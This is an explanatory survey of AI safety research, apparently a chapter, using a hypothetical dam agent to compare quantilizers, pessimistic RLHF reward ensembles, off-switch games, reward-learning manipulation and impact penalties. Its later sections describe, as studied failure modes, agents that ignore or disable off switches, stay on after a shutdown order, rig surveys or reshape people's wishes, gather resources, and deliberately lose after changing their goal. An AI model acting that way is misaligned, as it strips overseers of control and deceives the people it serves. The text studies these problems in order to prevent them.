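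In the experiments, it mattered even more whether the robot found the worst weights for a whole route or separately for each step. Working step by step is more pessimistic, because it allows lava to be terrible at one step and grass at the next, even if no single hypothesis makes both terrible. It was also much more reliable, because the robot has only a limited sample of hypotheses, and the sample may not contain one that captures every terrain's worst case.

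### Staying close to what people ordinarily do

An agent could also limit the damage by behaving roughly as people do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest proxy score among those that people might take.

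A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as people do. If actions can cause harm that the proxy leaves out, the expected amount of that harm is therefore at most 1/q times what ordinary behaviour would cause, or ten times when q = 0.1.

Suppose human operators have set the lake anywhere from 2 metres below today's level to 2 metres above, with all levels equally likely. The proxy is revenue, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the lowest tenth of these levels, between −2 and −1.6 metres, and lowers the lake by 1.8 metres on average. The total is −1.62 if θ = +1 and +1.98 if θ = −1, instead of −45 and +55. The harm is much smaller, but the agent still lowers the lake because that raises revenue, and it has learned nothing about the residents.

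The guarantee about costs doesn't apply here in its simple form. If θ = +1, the operators' average hidden cost is zero, because the harm they did by lowering the lake cancels the good they did by raising it. The guarantee would therefore limit the quantilizer's hidden cost to ten times zero, but its actual cost to the residents is 1.8, because it keeps the harmful half of the operators' behaviour and drops the half that made up for it.

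Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when the hidden part of the reward can be positive as well as negative. Let k be the average hidden loss in ordinary behaviour, and let c be the most that any action can gain in hidden reward. The total is then guaranteed to be at least

(average proxy score) − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

If θ = +1, an agent confined to the operators' range has c = 2 and k = 0, so its guarantee is 0.18 − 18, or about −17.8. This guarantee holds, but it is far below the actual value of −1.62. If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than that of either imitation or plain optimisation. An unknown direction is close to the case with no limits, because the hidden reward may be large and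 either positive or negative.

Imitation helps if the people being imitated know the direction. If the operators had known that the residents wanted more water, they would have kept the lake between 0 and +2, and the same quantilizer would raise it by 0.1 metres on average. It would still prefer the lowest of those levels, but it couldn't harm the residents. The base distribution contains information about θ, which the agent can use without learning θ. Operators who cared only about electricity would not supply that information.

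Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards and human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the agent had to get a car out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the true reward subtracted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and earned less true reward than quantilizers. But a quantilizer did substantially better than pure imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the demonstrations.

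MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the lake's operators adjust its level every year by up to 2 metres relative to its current level. Their changes average out to zero, but the quantilizer lowers the lake by about 1.8 metres a year. The lake is dry after 28 years, even though a human operator might have made any one of those changes.

### Pessimistic reward models

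Developers face a similar problem on a larger scale when they train a language model against a reward model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. As a precaution, developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward for any answer that the models score differently.

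Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular ways of doing this belong to one family. They replace an uncertain reward r with

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

This ranks options exactly as the risk-averse curve does, with a = 1/β. The formula gives the ensemble's mean score when β is very large and the lowest score in the ensemble when β is close to zero. In between, if the scores follow a bell curve, it subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which is the usual way to penalise uncertainty. At the lake, the agent lowers the water by about 0.1β metres, so it barely changes the level when β is close to zero and drains the lake once β reaches about 500.

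They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who can change the agent's probabilities to make its choice look worse, but who faces a larger penalty the further it moves them. If the agent lowers the lake by 0.1 metres with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of θ = +1 from 50% to 55%. The mean weight is then 0.1, which cancels the revenue from another metre, so the agent stops lowering the lake.

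Uncertainty alone doesn't require this pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, β ln E[e^(r/β)], from a standard way of treating control as probabilistic inference. This version raises the reward of uncertain options, so with β = 1 an agent would value draining the lake at 54.3 instead of 5. Designers choose the pessimistic version because they worry about overrated answers.

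The variance penalty can also be too large. If the agent lowers the lake by 10 metres, the two hypotheses give totals of −9 and +11, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 100. With β = 1 the penalised score is −49, far below the total of −9 under the worse hypothesis. Small ensembles add error to the variance estimate, typically about 71% with five models.

An ensemble can protect against a wrong sign only if its members don't all make the same mistake. Suppose the residents want more water (θ = +1), and ten reward models each estimate θ as +1 or −1.

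| Models with the right sign | Using the mean | Total | Using the pessimistic formula, β = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | Fills the lake | +9 | Raises it 0.6 m | +0.5 |
| 5 of 10 | Empties it | −45 | Lowers it 0.1 m | −0.1 |
| 2 of 10 | Empties it | −45 | Lowers it 0.8 m | −0.7 |
| None | Empties it | −45 | Empties it | −45 |

Two dissenting models out of ten are enough to prevent nearly all the harm, but they also prevent nearly all the benefit when most of the models are right. Pessimism has no effect when all the models agree, because there is no variance to penalise.

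Random noise in the labels tends to make the models disagree, especially if each trains on a different part of the data, but a systematic error usually doesn't. If people misread the question about the lake, or a bug reverses every label, all ten models will learn the same wrong direction. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the members of an ensemble can share failures. A bug like the one in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment could even make the agent seek out options on which the models disagree. If it flipped the sign of the final score after the penalty, the mean minus a multiple of the variance would become minus the mean plus that multiple.

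When the training data contain nothing about a quantity, the models in a good ensemble would disagree about its direction, just as a robot using inverse reward design is unsure about lava. Models that start from one pretrained language model may instead all inherit the same guess. Hahami and colleagues say the penalty is useful only if the spread of scores matches how wrong the models are. Standard training makes this harder, they note, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They recommend preserving annotators' confidence levels and using training objectives that reward accurate probabilities.

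Other recent methods differ mainly in where the pessimism comes from:

- *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has one model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty.
- *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates the uncertainty from ensembles or by prompting a language model, and includes it when training the policy.
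- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against an opponent that looks for highly rated answers, so that the model learns to rate them lower.

The opponent can expose a score that is too high, but it can't expose a low score for something people want. None of these techniques provides new evidence about whether people want more or less of a quantity. Caution also has a downside, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that taking the lowest score in an ensemble can hurt performance.

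These methods need a reference point as well. Comparisons reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this by subtracting each model's average score on existing answers to the prompt before taking the lowest score. An answer that resembles the average of the data then looks safe. This choice did best in Lavaland, and it has the same weakness here. If the residents had only ever compared levels between 40 and 50 metres, with an average of 45, a worst-case agent that didn't know whether they wanted the lake higher or lower would lower it by 5 metres.

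## When should an agent ask, wait or let itself be stopped?

The cautious rules limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the agent can't learn from them what the residents want. If it can ask the residents before it moves the water, it may not have to guess. But asking takes time and people's attention, so the agent needs a way to decide whether an answer is worth having. It also needs a way to decide what to do if the answer is "stop".

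### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. To calculate it, we find the best expected total after each possible answer, average these over the answers, and subtract the best expected total without asking.

At even odds, a straight-line agent that can't ask drains the lake, for an expected total of 5. With a perfectly reliable answer, it would score +9 by filling the lake if the residents wanted more water and +55 by draining it if they wanted less. The average is 32, so the answer is worth 32 − 5 = 27. An agent that is 90% sure the residents want more water (θ = +1) would fill the lake without asking, for an expected total of 7. The answer would raise that to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 55 = 13.6, so it is worth only 6.6.

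The answer is worth the most, 29.7, when the agent gives θ = +1 a probability of 55%. At that probability, filling and draining the lake have the same expected total, so the agent has no reason to prefer either based on its own beliefs.

A less reliable answer is worth less, and may be worth nothing. Under the noisy-choice model, one resident's choice between two levels a metre apart matches her wishes 73% of the time. At even odds, seeing that choice is worth about 10.9. It is worth nothing to an agent that is 90% sure of θ = +1, because the agent would still be 77% sure after a vote for the lower level and would still fill the lake.

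An agent that barely changes the water level can also have a good reason to ask. With squared losses (k = 0.05) and a favourite level either 10 metres above or 10 metres below today's, the agent lowers the lake by only 1 metre. The variance term, kσ², does not affect that choice, but it equals the value of a perfect answer, which is 5 here.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, since the agent can always ignore it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions. Learning must not change the agent's options or what it values. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

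Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly can be right to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can also be right to refuse, because the information might mislead it. The worst-case agent from the lake example would leave the water alone whatever the result of a noisy vote, so the vote has no value to it.

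### The off-switch game

The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering one action. The action is worth u to a person, who knows u, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

1. It can act immediately, which is worth the mean of u.
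2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person lets it go ahead if u is positive and switches it off if u is negative, so this is worth the mean of max(u, 0).

Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, waiting is never worse than the other two. Its advantage over the better of them is

Δ = min( P(u > 0) · E[u | u > 0], P(u < 0) · E[−u | u < 0] ).

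The first term is the good the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Both terms are above zero whenever the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, so even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good does better by waiting for approval.

If u follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the first two options are both worth 0, and the third is worth

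∫₀^∞ u · e^(−u²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) du = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

A robot that is twice as uncertain therefore gains twice as much from leaving its off switch alone.

Suppose the agent at the lake proposes draining it, which is worth +55 or −45 at even odds. Acting immediately has an expected value of 5, and asking permission first has an expected value of 27.5. Asking permission is still worth less than knowing θ, which has an expected value of 32, because a refusal leaves the lake at 50 metres when the residents would have liked it full.

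The result depends on the person's use of the switch reflecting what she wants. If she pressed it at random, or lightning could trip it, waiting would be worth only some fraction of the mean of u, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers against exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it more obedient. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it defer more reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

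### When people give wrong answers

People sometimes press the wrong button. Let p(u) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and let p′(u) be how fast that probability rises with u. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² · E[p′(u)] − |μ| · P(override),

where an override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions follow u closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would have little to do with how well it was driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

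The table applies this to an agent that proposes draining the lake. Once it has asked, it must do what the residents tell it.

| How sure it is that they want less water | Value of draining without asking | Value of asking, with no errors | Most it would pay to ask | Error rate above which it won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 45% |
| 90% | 45 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 54 | 54.45 | 0.45 | 0.8% |

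As the agent becomes more confident, a smaller fee or a lower error rate is enough to stop it from asking. Neth makes the same point with an assistant program deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. Booking it is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the program should book without asking if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. Her answer could be wrong because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

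A robot still needs to be uncertain about u to have a reason to let a fallible person overrule it. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (Benavoli et al., 2025) reaches the same conclusion for several models of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

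Neth accepts that it can be rational for an agent to ignore people when they are probably wrong, but points out that this undermines the purpose of the game. Designers wanted a deferential robot because they can't write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the robot's prior beliefs about people's wishes, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

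An agent can also listen to an answer without obeying it. If it is free to ignore the answer, it can always ask, because by its own estimate asking can't hurt. Neth calls this incentive to listen "cold comfort". Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the residents want less water and thinks they answer wrongly 2% of the time. If they tell it not to drain the lake, it is still 67% sure that they want less, and it drains the lake anyway.

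### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant program has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the program knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

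| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

She doesn't know which code the program has, so if it always asks, her best policy is to say yes only if she has version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the program instead runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The program then sometimes acts without permission, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

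Garber and colleagues prove that the program can always defer to the person if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, changes that seem likely to make the program defer more can make it defer less. These include giving the person more information, giving the program less, and letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. If the program can tell the person everything it has seen, however, she can safely make every decision.

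At the lake, the residents know θ and the agent knows how the gates and turbines behave. A resident who hears only "May I lower the water?" could be thinking of half a metre when the agent means 50 metres. So the agent should describe the consequences when it asks.

### Choosing what to ask about

An agent that affects many quantities can't ask about them all. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post by Freedman and Gleave, describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would never do anything unwelcome, but it would need so much attention as to be practically useless. Similarly, if each question about the lake reduced the value of the outcome by 1, an agent that asked before lowering the water by each metre would lose 50 over 50 metres, more than the 27 that a perfect answer is worth.

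*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out how a robot could ask as little as possible. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, but not locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the unknown features, and treats them as locked until somebody tells it otherwise.

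In their example, the robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The others go through a door that the robot would have to open, and some also require moving a box. To find out which features matter, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and the best plan is to cross the carpet, which dirties it. It then plans again as if it had to leave the carpet unchanged, and the best plan is to move a box and open a door. It repeats this with other combinations of features it must leave unchanged, until the plans involve no new features. If none of the plans changes a feature, knowing whether the robot may change it wouldn't make a difference, so the robot doesn't ask. In the example, it doesn't need to ask about one box and one door.

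The robot may still have more questions than it can ask. Zhang and colleagues let it ask about k features at once, and use minimax regret to choose them. Regret here is how much better the robot would have done by asking about a different set of features. For each possible set of k features, the robot finds the answers that would make this regret largest. It then picks the set whose largest regret is smallest.

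They tested the method in 1,500 trials on a grid of 36 squares with 10 carpets placed at random. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty for crossing bare floor, and one route was always safe. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler method, which built its question by adding the most promising carpets first, did almost as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all 10 were relevant.

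In an extension of the example, the robot could also ask whether it might leave the door open. With the simpler method, it used both its questions on the door. With Zhang and colleagues' method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one more step and a shorter route could save several. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), considers a robot that starts without a safe plan. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

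These questions are about whether the agent may make a change, not which change people want. At the lake, an agent using this method would ask whether it may lower the water, since that earns revenue. It would never ask about raising the water, because no plan for earning revenue involves raising it. If the residents wanted a full lake, the agent would leave the water at 50 metres and never learn what they wanted. An agent that included θ in its objective would ask, because the answer could be worth 9 to it.

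### Waiting for the answer

An answer may take time to arrive. At even odds, draining the lake today has an expected total of 5, and waiting for a perfect answer has an expected total of 32 if the delay does not reduce later totals. If the delay reduces every later total by a fraction d, the expected total from waiting is 32(1 − d), so the agent should wait unless d is more than 84%. If the agent is 90% sure that the residents want more water, the limit is 49%.

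This assumes the agent can still move the water either way when the answer comes. Suppose it can't hold the lake at 50 metres until then and has to fill or drain it today. It can drain a full lake in a few weeks but can never refill an empty one. If it drains the lake now, the answer will come too late to change anything, and the expected total is 5. If it fills the lake, it can keep the water for +9 or drain it later for +55, so the expected total is 32, minus half of any harm the high water does to residents who turn out to want less. The agent should fill the lake unless that harm would exceed 54. If it expected no answer, it would drain the lake instead.

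Option value is the extra value of a choice that leaves other choices available. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify postponing an irreversible development even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Zhang and colleagues' robot can apply the same idea on a small scale by treating a door as something it can open as long as it closes the door before the end.

Keeping options open can require action. Suppose engineers offer to make the dam 10 metres taller. At even odds, the extra height is worthless to an agent that expects to learn nothing, because it will drain the lake anyway. An agent that expects to learn what the residents want would gain 18 instead of 9 if they want more water, so it would pay up to 4.5 for the taller dam. It might also pay for pumps or buy the downstream farmers' water rights.

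An agent that is waiting to learn what people want has more reason to gain control over resources than one that acts on a guess, because more water, money and equipment are useful whether people turn out to want more or less of the quantity. The farmers may object, but if the agent's hypotheses cover only the residents' wishes about the lake, it won't count the harm to the farmers.

An agent's incentive to keep learning can also conflict with an order to stop. The original off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot told to stop has nothing left to do. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the person rejects the first action and tells the robot to switch off, the robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good. It does better by staying on, doing nothing for the rest of that round, and proposing the second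 action in the next. Similarly, an agent that proposed draining the lake and was told to shut down would stay on to ask about filling it.

Freedman and Gleave suggest giving the person a third button, "wait", so that she can reject a plan without ending the game. If she still chooses "off", the robot can conclude that none of its plans are good. They note that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or ask again, and rarely carry out the rejected plan. This is a milder failure than disabling the switch and going ahead.

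They also expect people to make more mistakes when judging long plans, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but it would require many more questions. A commenter doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since someone asked to approve each bit a computer sends over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do.

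### When the agent has finished learning

The incentive to defer disappears once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn. It could watch the residents, read their letters, become almost certain of θ, and then have no reason to let them overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

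This may do no harm if the agent has learned the right answer, but it could also become certain of something false. Suppose the residents want the lake 4 metres higher, but the agent considers only θ = +1 and θ = −1. Ten residents vote for more water, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1 in favour of θ = +1, and the agent starts to fill the lake. At 54 metres people begin to complain. If each complaint counts as one vote for less water, the agent dismisses the first nine as mistakes and keeps filling. The tenth brings the odds back to even, and the agent drains the lake.

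Some researchers reply that this is an argument for including better hypotheses, since an agent that had considered a favourite level would have understood the complaints. They are right, but people want an off switch precisely for the errors that the designers didn't foresee.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses a case where the error is a reversed sign. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

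A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. This lowers the score by 50 in 5% of cases, or by 2.5 on average, which is more than the robot can gain in all the other cases together. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot understands that the person wants it to stop but expects to score more by continuing.

The same error at the lake would make the agent's questions harmful. If an agent with θ reversed learns what the residents want, it does the opposite, for a total of −45 or −11, averaging −28 at even odds. If it had learned nothing, it would have drained the lake for revenue, averaging +5. So a perfect answer, worth 27 to an agent that works properly, lowers the average by 33 when the sign is wrong.

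Carey then supposes that the robot's code forces it to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty version will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a robot that works properly will shut down. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, so that it has no preference between the two. But then any trivial gain, such as a use for the switch's parts, will make it take the switch apart.

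Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the mechanism. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also separates obedience from the task. The agent has five scores, for deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. It ranks them strictly, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi claims to prove that such an agent defers even when the person sees only part of the situation, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to scores learned with small errors. But a reversed sign in the deference score would not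 be a small error. Deference also doesn't settle which way the agent should move the water, so the residents still have to give the right orders.

### Steering the answer

An agent may also prefer some answers to others. At the lake, it can achieve a total of 55 if people want less water but only 9 if they want more. If its objective is to satisfy whatever wish the survey reports, it will prefer the survey to report that they want less. It could encourage that result by interviewing only people with flooded cellars, or by asking its questions just after a storm. Rigging the survey would raise its expected total from 32 to 55, so it would give up as much as 23 to do so.

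Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this problem with the example of a child who will become whatever a parent recommends, a banker or a doctor. The child finds it easier to succeed as a banker (a reward of 10) than as a doctor (a reward of 1), and can ask only one parent. What happens depends on how the parents would answer:

- If they are sure to agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them and can't influence the result. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable.
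- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable.
- If each parent is independently equally likely to say either, the child can't make "banker" more likely by asking one and not the other. The process is unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the result still depends on whom the child asked.

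The third kind of process can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to a win for the other side. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program changes its goal and then loses deliberately.

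If the learning process is riggable, meaning the agent can influence which goal it learns, the agent may choose a plan that is certain to do worse by every possible goal, because the plan leads it to adopt an easier one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend making the goal depend on a fact about the world that the agent can't change, and they describe how to use a counterfactual to convert any learning process into one of this kind. For example, the agent could aim to satisfy the wishes that the residents would have reported if it had never contacted them.

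The straight-line agent already treats θ as a fact of this kind. If it rigged a survey so that the result was sure to favour less water, the result would leave its odds at even, so it would gain nothing, as long as it understood how the survey worked. It could still gain by changing what the residents want. If a few dry years would get them used to a low lake, θ is no longer a fixed fact, and the agent could do better by making people easier to satisfy than by finding out what they want now.

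## Do penalties for side effects work when the good direction is unknown?

If an agent can't find out what the residents want, or might tamper with their answers, its designers could give it a reason to change as little as possible. They usually do this with an impact penalty, a term they subtract from the agent's reward in proportion to how far it changes the world. They have to choose what to measure and a baseline, the state of the world they measure change against. The penalty can apply to changes in a quantity itself, such as the depth of the lake, or to changes in what the agent could still achieve, such as the range of depths it could reach in the next five years.

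### Penalties on the quantity itself

The baseline is today's level of 50 metres, and β is the weight of the penalty. A decrease-only penalty subtracts β for every metre the lake falls and nothing if it rises. An absolute penalty subtracts β for every metre in either direction. The task reward is 0.1 for each metre the agent draws off, so either penalty stops it from lowering the lake if β is above 0.1.

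The two penalties differ when the task rewards an increase. Suppose the electricity grid pays the dam 0.1 for every metre of water it stores, and β is 0.2. An agent with the decrease-only penalty fills the lake, for a total of +11 if θ = +1 and −9 if θ = −1. An agent with the absolute penalty leaves the lake alone. A decrease-only penalty suits a quantity like the number of unbroken vases, but using it at the lake assumes that more water is better, which the designers don't know.

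The absolute penalty assumes that the baseline is a good place to stay, even though it doesn't assume a direction. With β = 1, the agent maximises −|x| − 0.1x. The worst-case planner that measured from today's level maximises the same score, so the baseline is equivalent to that planner's reference point. An agent would also use this formula if it was certain that the residents liked 50 metres best and lost 1 for every metre away from it.

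### Low impact on everything

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, extended the absolute penalty to the whole world. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. To make this comparison meaningful, they suggest sending the "on" signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

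One version of R uses millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all of these variables, the penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

The designers don't have to measure the variables or know which values are good. They hope that no agent could take over the world without disturbing some of the variables. In another version, R is the largest difference that switching the agent on makes to the expected value of any function in a large set of utility functions. If the set included one function that increased with the lake's water level and one that decreased with it, the agent would face a penalty for raising or lowering the lake.

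Both versions compare probabilities or expected values because every action changes the world in some way. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as a large impact, because many trivial events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots.

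The weight μ is hard to choose. The designers could start with a weight so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. This happens in the lake example if R is the number of metres the agent moves the water. The agent then leaves the lake alone at μ = 0.11 and empties it at μ = 0.09. If R is the square of that number, the agent lowers the lake by 0.05/μ metres, which is 1 metre at μ = 0.05 and 10 metres at μ = 0.005. Whether the agent responds gradually therefore depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its weight.

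Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that people want a low *negative* impact, not a low impact overall. They suggest making exceptions for impacts that people want. For example, an AI could recommend one of a thousand stocks, and its owners could announce a year later whether that stock had done best. The penalty would compare only worlds in which they announced a success. The AI could then make them rich, but everything else would have to look as it would if they had picked the stock by luck. In another example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid. Each plans as if the other is switched off and the laser will therefore miss, so each expects to have little impact.

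Designers can write these exceptions only if they can describe the good outcome in advance. They often can for the task itself, but they can't write an exception for improving the lake if they don't know whether that means more water or less. They could exempt whatever level the residents vote for, but then the agent has to ask the residents.

### Penalties on what the agent can still achieve

Other penalties measure options instead of outcomes. An early approach penalised an agent for making it impossible to return to the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The approach also fails if the task itself can't be undone. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it faces no further penalty for other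 irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every state the world could be in. If the agent needs n steps to get from state s to state g, the reachability of g is

R(s; g) = γⁿ,

where γ is 1 or slightly less. If g is out of reach, its reachability is 0. (When the results of actions are uncertain, the formula uses the average of γⁿ.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state s′:

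d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0),

where the sum covers all N states g. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. The agent never pursues these goals, but the penalty depends on how well it could pursue them. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, if Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i starting from s, the penalty is

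d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

This method is called attainable utility preservation. The first formula uses truncated differences, which count only losses of ability. The second uses absolute differences, which also count gains. Designers can use either kind of difference with either list.

### Guarding the lake in both directions

Suppose the agent can raise the lake's level by 1 metre a year or lower it by 10. Its two auxiliary goals are to reach the highest level and the lowest level it can within five years. The level is 50 metres today, so the agent could raise it to 55 or lower it to 0.

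| Depth after the agent acts | Highest attainable in five years | Lowest attainable in five years | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 60 m | 10 m | 5 | 7.5 |
| 50 m | 55 m | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 45 m | 0 m | 5 | 5 |
| 0 m | 5 m | 0 m | 25 | 25 |

Raising the lake to 60 metres makes the agent 5 metres better at the first goal and 10 metres worse at the second. The truncated penalty counts only the loss, so its average over the two goals is 5. The absolute penalty counts both changes, so its average is 7.5. Lowering the lake to 40 metres makes the agent 10 metres worse at the first goal. It doesn't change how well the agent can do at the second, because the agent could already empty the lake within five years. Both penalties are therefore 5.

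The truncated penalty therefore applies whether the agent raises or lowers the water, whereas a decrease-only penalty on the depth itself would apply only when the agent lowers it. The difference comes from having opposite goals on the list. With only the first goal, the agent could fill the lake without incurring the truncated penalty. With only the second, it could drain the lake without incurring even the absolute penalty.

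Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, so they didn't have to know what people wanted. For each goal, they gave every state of a small grid world a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a test where the agent could push a crate into a corner. If we treat each random goal at the lake as a coin toss between high and low water, the chance that all the goals favour the same direction is 1 in 16 with five goals and negligible with 30.

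### How to scale the penalty

The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

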